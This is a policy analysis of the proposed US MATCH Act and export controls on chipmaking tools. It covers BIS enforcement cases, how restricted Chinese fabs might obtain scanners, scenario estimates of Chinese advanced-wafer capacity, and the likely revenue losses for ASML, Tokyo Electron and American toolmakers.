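The case confirms that BIS will apply the FDP rule to a finished product because of one machine in the factory. But Seagate is based in California, and it settled, so no court reviewed this use of the rule. A foreign toolmaker may learn more from the companies that had stopped shipping, which included the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. South Korea's SK Hynix said it had asked for a licence.

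Applied Materials' case involved chipmaking tools but not the FDP rule. The company had built ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer, in Massachusetts. After the 2020 letter, it partly built SMIC's machines there, shipped them with the remaining parts to South Korea for assembly and testing, and then sent them to China. Its trade staff believed the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines into Korean products. BIS ruled that this test, which comes from customs law, does not apply under the EAR, so the machines were still American.

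BIS (2026) said the fine was the maximum allowed by law and noted that the employees responsible had left the company. Applied Materials said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without action, according to Freifeld and Ward.

The case proves little about US jurisdiction over ASML's scanners, since a scanner built in Veldhoven contains many German and Dutch components that never passed through the United States. It matters more to a company that assembles American kits in Malaysia or Singapore. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test* notes that BIS didn't say how much foreign content would make a machine assembled from such kits foreign.

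The two German cases are the closest precedents. The legal theory against Bosch was much like the one against Seagate. Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that two Bosch subsidiaries had sold products to Huawei that were made with equipment that was itself a product of US technology. The sales lasted four years, until September 2024, and Bosch disclosed them voluntarily. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute, and Bosch agreed to give up $11.4 million in profits. Holland & Knight (2026) says the outcome shows the benefits of voluntary disclosure.

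Exyte's parts, mostly flowmeters and pressure gauges, came from suppliers already in China. Its Chinese staff didn't realise that a delivery from a Chinese distributor to a Chinese customer could need an American licence. A specialist quoted by Kharon said non-US companies may not think of such transfers as regulated. Exyte disclosed the deliveries and accepted BIS's jurisdiction over it in the settlement attached to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*.

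Large European companies have therefore paid American fines for sales by their foreign subsidiaries, but neither German company challenged BIS's jurisdiction in court, and both cases concerned buyers on the Entity List. None of the five cases shows what a toolmaker would do if its government had approved the sale of a machine it had made and objected to the American rule.

### How a restricted fab could still get a machine

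A Chinese fab could evade the licence requirement by ordering tools through a company in a third country. This would be difficult with a new immersion scanner, because ASML's staff install it and would notice if there were no fab at the delivery address. Used machines, lasers and small etching tools are easier to send on to China. Investigators could compare a country's imports of chipmaking equipment with what its fabs have installed. If Malaysia imported 40 etching machines of one type and its fabs could account for only 25, investigators would have reason to trace the other 15.

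Stan reported that the Chip Security Act, part of the same defence package as the MATCH Act, would give the Commerce Department a year to require proof, such as audits or location checks, that chips sold abroad had not been smuggled. Location checks would suit scanners even better, since there are far fewer scanners than chips and they already send fault data to the manufacturer.

A buyer inside China can also act for someone else, even if it has been the seller's customer for years. In 2024 the Canadian research company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese design company, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Taiwan's economic ministry, the client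 involved had been a TSMC customer since before the 2020 deadline.

Scanners are harder to inspect than processors, which anyone can buy and open, because they stay inside guarded buildings. Investigators would have to work backwards from the chips, which show how fine the lines are but seldom which machine printed them. Purchase records may be more useful. For example, a fab that orders twice as many scanners as it has room for is probably buying for someone else.

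Two fabs on the same site can share a scanner if workers carry wafers from one fab to the other and back. The scanner's serial number and location would still match the licence, but its operating log would look different, because advanced chips need more exposures and tighter alignment than ordinary ones. The toolmaker could spot this if its contract gave it the logs and its engineers still visited. A full ban on servicing would end those visits.

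BIS can't easily check compliance itself, because its officers need the agreement of China's Ministry of Commerce to inspect a Chinese factory, and the ministry arranges the visit. Under a BIS policy in place since October 2022, if a company's government blocks an inspection, BIS restricts the company after 60 days and moves to put it on the Entity List after another 60. This gives an unlisted fab a reason to let inspectors in. SMIC is already on the list, so it has much less to lose by refusing. A licence could require the buyer to accept visits before delivery and let the toolmaker withhold software if the buyer later refused them.

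### Whether Washington would punish ASML

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and TSMC uses them to make the most advanced American-designed chips. A full denial order would cut off the supply of light sources those machines need. This would soon hurt American chip designers, so ASML has good reason to doubt that Washington would issue one.

The record supports that doubt. BIS attached denial orders to the Seagate and Applied Materials settlements but suspended both. ArentFox Schiff notes that Applied Materials' suspension depends on paying the fine and completing two audits, not on avoiding new violations. Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more over the chip in Huawei's processor, but no penalty appears to have followed. When BIS did cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, ZTE halted its main operations within weeks.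 Washington lifted the order about three months after imposing it, in return for a large fine and other conditions.

The US government could still punish ASML in ways that spare the American chip supply. It could fine the company twice the value of an illegal sale, or refuse licences for American parts in machines bound for China while allowing them in machines for Taiwan and Arizona. Reagan narrowed his penalties in 1982 for a similar reason. Tokyo Electron is more vulnerable to a broad order because American companies already compete with it in etching and deposition. Its coating machines, however, would be harder to replace.

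Even an unlikely order can affect a company's decision if it would cause a large enough loss. In the scanner example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €10 billion has an expected cost of €10 million, half the profit on the sale. Combined with the maximum fine, this would make the sale not worth the risk once the chance of getting caught reached one in twelve. Executives also have to consider the risk of arrest when they travel.

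TSMC was still cautious in November 2026. After a new BIS rule stopped chip factories from relying on a customer's own description of a design's performance, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, including makers of phone and car chips (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). However, Taiwan's government hadn't told TSMC to resist, whereas the Dutch government might tell ASML to.

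If ASML stopped believing the threat, it would probably make a disputed repair or sell an older scanner before risking an openly illegal sale. BIS would then have to respond to a small violation or let other companies see that it hadn't. American toolmakers would still face the full penalties at home, and their complaint about unequal rules would be stronger than before the mandate. A law that set out smaller penalties in advance, starting with restrictions on parts for machines bound for China, would give BIS a way to respond without shutting down EUV production.

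## Estimating how far a mandate would slow Chinese chipmaking

Even a well-enforced mandate is worth having only if it reduces what Chinese fabs can make. Its supporters argue that AI capability depends on advanced chips, that China must increasingly make those chips itself, and that its fabs can't do so without foreign tools. Their least certain claim is that cutting off the tools would reduce output before Chinese toolmakers could replace them.

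### From AI models to Chinese fabs

Chinese AI companies still have trouble replacing American chips. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks computing power, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend processors but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Chinese companies have built AI models that Fortune (2026) calls globally competitive, although China makes far less AI computing power than the United States designs and sells. Halving China's chip supply would therefore not halve the quality of its models. It would probably do more to limit how many people can use them and how many experiments researchers can run.

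China has also had other sources of chips. Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, which will make Chinese fabs more important. But if the US government lets Nvidia sell more chips to China, a mandate on tools will do less to limit Chinese AI.

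The fabs' dependence on foreign tools is easier to show. Ball (2025) told Congress that every chip Huawei makes depends on ASML's immersion scanners, as does all the memory that AI chips need. ASML has about 98.7% of the world market for these machines.

### How much China makes now

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Because HBM is scarce in China, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up every source of memory the company could use. The median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory instead of HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

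Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, and they are much faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into the number of Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip, that could do the same arithmetic. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. The estimate of smuggling is the weakest input, because it relies on unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors. The comparison leaves out other Chinese designers such as Cambricon, which targeted 500,000 chips for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

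CXMT makes most of China's HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures, so its forecast isn't an independent check on them. Mujtaba, in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reports that CXMT has had trouble with a newer type of HBM and delayed it to the second half of 2026, so the figures could prove too high.

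*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's advanced logic capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The SemiAnalysis analysts call these figures conservative. The figures exclude the fabs that Huawei is building and don't show how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer.

Analysts disagree about whether processors or memory limit China's AI chip production more. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points to processors, which SMIC makes, while Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis point to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A rough calculation supports the second view. Huawei's newest AI chip has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a wafer holds about 140 such dies. If 40% of them work, one wafer provides enough for 28 chips. Making 1.5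 million chips a year would take about 4,500 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's estimated capacity. Larger dies or more defects could double or triple the number of wafers needed.

However, *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor article on TMTPost, estimated in July 2026 that Huawei takes 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity. If so, Huawei either uses most of that share for phone and server chips or gets far fewer working AI chips per wafer than the calculation assumes.

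Estimates of how many immersion scanners China has are rougher. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. That figure probably leaves out most older "dry" machines, since the House Select Committee on the CCP found that ASML sold most of its dry systems to China in both 2023 and 2024. The American Enterprise Institute counted roughly 90 immersion scanners delivered to China in 2024, according to Vested Finance's *Is China finally building chip machines that threaten ASML?* Tom's Hardware reports that ASML shipped 129 immersion machines that year, about 70% of them to China, which supports this count. A reasonable guess for the whole fleet is about 300, allowing for purchases before 2021 and after 2024.

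China spent a record $49.5 billion on equipment for its fabs in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. The five leading foreign toolmakers took in $38 billion from Chinese customers that year for equipment and servicing. Chinese spending fell in 2025. China accounted for 33% of ASML's sales that year, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, TrendForce reports. ASML's total sales for 2026 are forecast at €43–45 billion, so its sales to China would be about €9 billion. Some reports apply the 20% only to machine sales, which would make the China figure lower.

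### Which tools Chinese companies can replace

Domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The share includes tools for old production lines, so it is weak evidence of whether a fab could make 7 nm chips with Chinese equipment alone.

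| Type of tool | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 | In regular use or on sale | In testing or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deposition and etching** | Over 40% each | Wide ranges from Naura and AMEC | Newer models from SiCarrier, a company linked to Huawei |
| **Inspection and measurement** | 25% | Tools from several Chinese suppliers | Newer models from SiCarrier |
| **DUV lithography** | 18% for all lithography | Mostly machines for older chips and packaging | Immersion scanners at a few fabs |
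| **EUV lithography** | None | None | A laboratory prototype that produces light but has not exposed a wafer |

China could replace foreign suppliers soonest in deposition and etching. Rhodium Group judged in December 2024 that tools from Naura and AMEC remained significantly behind the best foreign ones. In 2026 ChinaTalk was less worried about the quality of Chinese tools than about their speed and supply, because they might process fewer wafers an hour and their makers would struggle to replace Tokyo Electron's machines quickly. Naura is past the prototype stage, as it was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025.

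Inspection tools are less advanced. A fab that can't find defects early has a harder time improving its yield, so a shortage of these tools could reduce output even if the fab had enough machines for every other step.

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a Shanghai company was making immersion scanners. Planned output is about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with about 130 a year at ASML. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, identified the maker as the state-owned company Aishengna.

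The first machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which will test them before relying on them. Nobody has published their speed or accuracy. The Financial Times compared a related scanner that SMIC began testing in 2025 to an ASML model from 2008. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and supplier delays have limited production. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coating that immersion lithography needs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

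Other announcements deserve even more caution. Bits&Chips relayed a Korean report that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE was already mass-producing a scanner that could make 10 nm chips, but the report gave no specifications. The most advanced machine SMEE is known to ship is a dry scanner for 90 nm chips.

The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to forecast when Chinese scanners could support large-scale 7 nm production. One method takes the 27 to 30 years that the industry needed to get from early DUV machines to 7 nm production in 2018 and adds them to different starting dates for China, which gives 2032 to 2038. The other treats China's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's 2007 machines and adds the 8 to 11 years that followed, which gives 2033 to 2036. For EUV, the same approach gives dates between 2037 and 2044.

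ASML is only one example, and China doesn't have to repeat its mistakes. Chinese companies can take apart imported machines, hire former ASML staff and use AI to speed up research. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030. The July news doesn't settle who is right, because the AI Futures Project had already allowed for Chinese scanners entering production in 2027. It expected those scanners to make 28 nm chips well before they could make 7 nm chips in volume.

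### What earlier controls did

The clearest effect of earlier controls was stockpiling. The United States announced limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China that month, out of 13 million that China acquired from all suppliers. Those 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips.

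Chinese fabs stockpiled tools too. Between early 2022 and early 2024, the average price of lithography machines imported into China more than tripled, while the average price of ASML's non-EUV machines worldwide rose by about 20%. Rhodium Group concluded that Chinese buyers had switched to more advanced models. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases. CSIS took this to mean that many tools had not yet been installed.

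The American controls also led restricted Chinese companies to shift purchases from American toolmakers to ASML and Tokyo Electron. Patel and colleagues say that Japanese suppliers charged extra for rush orders while waiting for their own government's rules. For some purchases, the controls therefore changed the supplier more than they delayed the sale.

Production has become slower and more expensive, although controls are only part of the reason. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone chip made with SMIC's newest process. The chip had more transistors in the same area than earlier SMIC chips but was still much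 less efficient than foreign ones.

SMIC has still made money despite all this. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and it was raising prices, as James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. James links this partly to US controls, which leave Chinese chip designers with few other manufacturers to use. SMIC's third-quarter net profit was 123.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*. SMIC can use those profits to buy more domestic tools.

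Judging what the controls achieved requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if China had enough HBM for all its advanced processors. With only Chinese HBM, they expected about 300,000. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million shows that Huawei avoided part of the loss by designing a chip around slower memory and using foreign stocks. The HBM controls seem to have reduced Huawei's output by millions of chips, but by far fewer than the original forecast implied.

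The effect of the tool controls is harder to estimate. TSMC went from making 7 nm chips in 2018 to making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, while SMIC still uses a 7 nm-class process in 2026. SMIC would probably be further ahead if it had received the EUV machine it ordered, though one machine would not have given it TSMC's experience or customers. Without any controls, Huawei would also have kept buying from TSMC. China would then have had more advanced chips, but perhaps a weaker chipmaking industry.

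### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Critics argue that controls defeat their own purpose because they push Chinese fabs to buy from Chinese toolmakers. Rhodium Group wrote in 2024 that US controls had "accelerated China's state-backed campaign" to replace foreign suppliers. The five largest listed Chinese makers of wafer-processing tools had grown at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the previous nine quarters.

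CSIS replies that Beijing sought self-sufficiency in chip technology long before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for it, and a 2015 roadmap set a target of Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the first general US controls. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States never restricted exports of that equipment.

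The history of YMTC supports both arguments. In 2019 the memory maker started a campaign to remove its American suppliers, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it had seen what happened to ZTE in 2018 and acted because it feared controls.

If controls are the main reason Chinese factories are buying more Chinese tools, those purchases should have risen sharply after October 2022, especially for types that foreign companies could no longer sell. If Beijing's plans matter more, growth should have been strong before 2022 and should depend mainly on how hard each tool is to make.

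Purchases fit the first explanation better, because the domestic share more than tripled in the three years to 2025. Research spending fits the second, because CSIS found that it grew very quickly at eight listed Chinese toolmakers before the controls and somewhat more slowly after 2021. That sample leaves out SMEE and Huawei's tool companies, which matter most for lithography. Progress on different tools also fits the second explanation, since Chinese companies have advanced least in lithography, where foreign restrictions are among the strictest.

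Controls therefore seem to have created customers for Chinese tools more than they have improved the tools. But customers help toolmakers improve, because a toolmaker learns from running thousands of wafers through a fab. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to use a homegrown lithography machine. Today a Chinese fab that can buy ASML's NXT:1980i has little commercial reason to risk using a Chinese machine. The MATCH Act would stop it from buying the ASML scanner, so the critics' argument is strongest for the older scanners that the Act would newly restrict.

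But Beijing has already given fabs a reason to buy domestic tools. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding production capacity have had to buy at least half the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers. The new immersion scanners also went into production while fabs could still buy from ASML. According to Ma, industry observers consider the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. The Global Times, a state newspaper, has an interest in reporting that view, but if it is correct, a new mandate would add little to China's determination.

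The best future test is whether Chinese fabs use domestic scanners for ordinary production even when they can buy ASML's. If they do, Beijing's policy is enough on its own to cause the switch. If orders for domestic scanners rise only after foreign sales stop, the controls are more responsible.

### Three scenarios to the end of 2031

A simple model shows what these uncertainties could mean for advanced logic chips. It starts with SMIC's estimated capacity of 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. It assumes that without a mandate, monthly capacity would grow by 20,000 wafers each year, the increase SemiAnalysis expects in 2027, and reach 160,000 by the end of 2031.

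The earlier uptime example implies that one immersion scanner could in theory process about 3,150 wafers a month. Fabs lose time to test wafers and repeated work, so the model uses 1,500. SMIC's advanced lines would then need only 40 of China's roughly 300 immersion scanners. Reaching 160,000 wafers a month would take another 67, fewer than China received in 2024. China could therefore expand advanced production for several years by moving scanners from fabs that make ordinary chips.

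Each year's total follows from the one before:

scanners next year = scanners this year × (1 − share lost to wear) + scanners moved from other fabs + Chinese scanners, adjusted for speed

In all three scenarios, fabs move five scanners a year to advanced lines.

**New sales stop.** China gets no more foreign scanners, but toolmakers keep servicing the old ones, so none are lost.

**Servicing stops too.** The scanners lose 15% of their output each year, even with local engineers and salvaged parts. The 15% is a guess.

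**Chinese replacements arrive early.** Foreign sales and servicing stop, but from 2029 Chinese toolmakers supply 20 scanners a year that can make 7 nm chips. Each is half as productive as an ASML machine but doesn't deteriorate, because its maker can service it.

| End of 2031 | Scanners on advanced lines, in ASML equivalents | Wafers a month | Compared with no mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mandate** | 107 | 160,000 | – |
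| **New sales stop** | 65 | 98,000 | −39% |
| **Servicing stops too** | 36 | 54,000 | −66% |
| **Chinese replacements arrive early** | 66 | 99,000 | −38% |

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the resulting wafers a month.

| Changed assumption | New sales stop | Servicing stops too | Replacements arrive early |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabs move no scanners** | 60,000 | 27,000 | 72,000 |
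| **Fabs move 13 a year** | 158,000 | 99,000 | 144,000 |
| **Scanners lose 5% a year** | No change | 80,000 | 125,000 |
| **Scanners lose 30% a year** | No change | 31,000 | 76,000 |
| **Chinese scanners are a quarter as productive as ASML's** | No change | No change | 77,000 |

The estimate depends most on how many scanners Chinese companies move from ordinary fabs to advanced ones. If they moved 13 a year, a ban on new sales would hardly reduce advanced production, but ordinary fabs would lose 65 machines over five years. Beijing would have to decide how many car and appliance chips to give up. A servicing ban would also make moving scanners harder, because fabs would have to reinstall them without ASML's staff.

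Stockpiling could also weaken the mandate. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML plans to raise its immersion output by 30% in 2027. That would let it build about 70 machines in the 150 days before the Act's deadline. If a third of them went to China, that would be 23 scanners, or more than four years' worth of transfers at five a year.

The early arrival of Chinese scanners would make up much of the loss, but output in 2031 would still be lower than without a mandate. Under these assumptions, the mandate would slow China over five years even if it were the only reason the scanners came early. Afterwards, China would have a lithography industry that the United States couldn't cut off. If volume production comes only in the mid-2030s, as the AI Futures Project expects, the second scenario is the better guide to 2031.

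These figures cover wafers, so they don't show how many AI chips China would make. Even 54,000 wafers a month is many times the roughly 4,500 that Huawei's AI chips might need in 2026. If Beijing gave those chips priority, phone chip production would fall first. Lower yields or a large increase in AI chip production could change this.

A mandate might slow AI chip production more by limiting the supply of memory. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML equipment, according to CSIS. CXMT would need many more tools to expand as planned, but it has already stockpiled years' worth of some equipment. Epoch AI found that most of the machines that bond stacked chips fall outside export controls. Chinese companies can still buy them from Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria, and Tokyo Electron can still sell China tools that etch the vertical connections in memory stacks. A mandate that blocked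 new immersion scanners but not these bonding and etching tools would miss some of the equipment China needs most to make more AI chips.

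## Estimating the costs to companies, allies and trade with China

A toolmaker loses a sale for each machine that a licence requirement keeps out of China, at least until it finds another buyer. Beijing could also retaliate, possibly against targets outside the chip industry.

### What toolmakers earn in China

The *Financial performance* chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report gives total sales of €32.7 billion, of which €24.5 billion came from machines and €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades. China's share of sales was about 30% according to Manufacturing Dive, which cites the report, and 33% according to Caixin Global (2026).

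Both figures can be right if the higher one counts only machines. China would then have spent about €8.1 billion on machines and €9.8 billion in total, leaving €1.7 billion for servicing and upgrades. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a lower figure of $1–1.5 billion as the usual estimate of servicing income. But the €1.7 billion is imprecise because the shares are rounded, and one percentage point of ASML's sales is about €330 million.

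The table also includes Nikkei's figures for Japan, as reported in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), and Lam's latest quarterly figures, from EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). The 2024 figures for sales to companies on US restricted lists come from the House Select Committee on the CCP.

| | Sales in China | What a mandate would reach | Servicing in China |
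|---|---|---|---|
| **ASML** | About €9.8bn, or 30% of sales, in 2025; about 20% expected in 2026 | Immersion scanners for most fabs; nearly everything for restricted fabs. Sales to listed companies: $2.98bn | $1–1.5bn a year |
| **Tokyo Electron** | 27% of sales in January–March 2026, down from a peak of 50% in 2024 | Nearly everything for restricted fabs. Sales to listed companies: $1.23bn | Allowed, even in advanced fabs |
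| **Advantest, Disco, Kokusai and Screen** | ¥1.47 trillion together with Tokyo Electron, year to March 2026 | Nearly everything for restricted fabs | Allowed, even in advanced fabs |
| **Applied Materials, KLA and Lam** | Lam: $2.89bn, or 35% of sales, in July–September 2026 | American versions of any newly listed tools. Sales to listed companies: $786m | Needs a licence in advanced fabs since 2022 |

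The Japanese companies are already losing business in China. The five suppliers' combined sales there fell 12% in the year to March 2026, the first fall on record, although Chinese spending on equipment stayed at about $49 billion in 2025. Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, attributes the fall to China's growing domestic industry.

Among Japan's five major chip equipment makers, sales to China fell by about 20% at the three that make wafer-processing machines, but rose by about 20% at Advantest, which makes chip testers, and by almost 10% at Disco (齐, 2026, *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*). The research firm MIR estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of etching equipment purchases rose from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025. An estimate of what a mandate would cost Tokyo Electron should therefore assume falling sales as its baseline, because Chinese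 competitors would have won some of the blocked orders anyway.

### Why the estimates for ASML differ

Published estimates of the possible loss range from $1–1.5 billion, which covers only servicing, to as much as $9 billion, which covers everything ASML sells in China. In April Suri put the possible loss at up to $8 billion. At about $1.17 to the euro, $9 billion is €7.7 billion and $8 billion is €6.8 billion, and either would be most of ASML's Chinese business.

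Losses that large would require a law that almost shut ASML out of China. The April texts don't go quite that far, because they exempt Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing Chinese plants and allow some older machines to go to unrestricted fabs.

ABC News reports that Morningstar, an investment research firm, thought the bill could threaten €5–7 billion of sales. Morningstar made this estimate soon after the bill was introduced, when the text covered more tools than the later House substitute. Morningstar also said ASML could redirect most of that demand elsewhere, so the figure isn't a forecast of lost income.

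JPMorgan estimated that the US law would cut ASML's total revenue by 10% and its earnings per share by about 12% (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). Earnings would fall by more than revenue because some costs stay the same when a company sells fewer machines. In the bank's worst case, ASML would lose up to half its income from servicing immersion scanners in China, and Chinese demand for less advanced equipment would fall by about a third.

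Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026) adds that the 10% refers to sales in 2028, but says the lost third would be demand for advanced equipment. The two reports also disagree about how much of its revenue ASML earns in China. Pascoe says about half, while Nieuws.nl says 20%, which matches the company's own forecast.

All these estimates came before the 8 December text of the defence bill. If that text is softer than the original, as Chris McGuire says, estimates based on the April bill may be too high.

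### From China revenue to lost sales

ASML forecasts total sales of €44–45 billion for 2026, according to AiSeek's *ASML’s third-quarter sales hit a record €11.7 billion, up 55%* (2026), an automated news summary. China's 20% share would be about €8.9 billion. The midpoint of the usual estimate for servicing is about €1.1 billion.

IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. If nearly all of those were immersion scanners, China spends about €5 billion a year on them. That leaves €2.8 billion for everything else, such as dry scanners and measuring tools.

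The table assumes that a mandate would block all immersion scanners and affect the rest as in Pascoe's account of JPMorgan's worst case. The proportions that ASML could sell elsewhere are guesses.

| ASML's China business, 2026 | Sales | Share blocked | Sales blocked | Share sold elsewhere | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immersion scanners** | €5.0bn | All | €5.0bn | 70% | €1.5bn |
| **Servicing and upgrades** | €1.1bn | Half | €0.6bn | None | €0.6bn |
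| **Other machines** | €2.8bn | One third | €0.9bn | One third | €0.6bn |
| **Total** | €8.9bn | | €6.5bn | | €2.7bn |

The blocked sales fall within Morningstar's range, but the lost sales are only 6% of ASML's total. ASML would lose €4.7 billion, or about 10%, if it could sell only 30% of the scanners elsewhere, and €1.7 billion, or 4%, if it could sell 90%. The scanner figure is a little high if some of those machines go to exempt foreign-owned fabs.

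Demand from other buyers is very strong. SEMI (2026) says that worldwide equipment sales in the third quarter were 45% higher than a year earlier. ASML planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). It still expects to fall short of demand in both years (Nordqvist 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

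That shortage may not affect every machine equally. Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CFO says low end of 2026 sales forecast range* reports that finance chief Roger Dassen expected ASML to meet demand for DUV machines, and said other regions could "partially" make up for lost Chinese sales. If ASML can already supply everyone who wants an immersion scanner, no other buyers are waiting for the ones it can't sell to China.

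Redirected sales may also just replace later ones. A South Korean fab that buys a scanner meant for a Chinese customer in 2027 may not need the one it would have bought in 2029. In that case, most of ASML's loss would come when the AI boom slowed.

Lost sales also overstate lost profit, because ASML would save the cost of building the machines. At its 2025 gross margin of 53%, losing €2.7 billion of sales would reduce its gross profit by about €1.4 billion.

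Supporters of the mandate say ASML will lose the Chinese market eventually whatever Washington does. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push foreign companies out, IO+ reports.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). In the same week, Dassen said the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Global Times, a state newspaper. The two statements are compatible if Chinese toolmakers lack motivation because their customers can still buy from ASML. Both men have an interest in keeping the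 Chinese market open to ASML.

### Whether equal rules would help American toolmakers

The bill's sponsors also argue that it is fair. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat who co-sponsored it, said that it "levels the competitive landscape", according to Manufacturing Dive. American toolmakers face restrictions that their competitors escape, and their sales to restricted Chinese companies have fallen while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron have risen. Lam said in October that US licence rules had already reduced its Chinese revenue and might reduce it further, EconoTimes reports.

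But Lam still depends more on China than ASML or Tokyo Electron does. It has lost certain customers because of US rules, though it can still sell to the wider Chinese market.

Equal rules wouldn't return those customers to American toolmakers, because no version of the bill is known to loosen American controls on them. Suppose a restricted fab spends $100 million a year on etching machines, with $70 million going to Tokyo Electron, $30 million to Chinese companies and nothing to Lam. If a mandate stops Tokyo Electron's sales, Lam still can't sell to the fab, which has to buy more Chinese machines or do without.

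American companies could even lose business. Fabs buy etching and deposition machines to use with scanners, so an ordinary fab that can't get immersion scanners may cancel an expansion that Lam would have helped to equip. The original bills would also have put some American etching and deposition tools under new countrywide controls.

American toolmakers might gain some sales at unrestricted fabs. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States. A fab that fears losing American supplies has a reason to choose Tokyo Electron over Lam, and that reason would be weaker if Washington could cut off both. But the fab could also choose a Chinese supplier, and Beijing already requires fabs that are expanding to buy half their equipment domestically. The fairness argument therefore supports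 treating competitors alike more strongly than it supports expecting American companies to earn more.

The American industry's position on the bill is less clear than its sponsors'. Many of the companies that commented on the 2022 controls wanted common rules with allies, but they may not want stricter rules or want Washington to impose them. Lam's warning in October was about the cost of US licence rules and doesn't show whether the industry supports the bill either.

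### How China could retaliate

Control of raw materials is Beijing's strongest means of pressure. Toolmakers, carmakers and many other manufacturers need rare-earth magnets. IO+ reports that Beijing is expected to answer the MATCH Act by limiting exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. Most of that cost would fall on companies that don't make or buy chipmaking tools, so it doesn't appear in estimates of ASML's losses.

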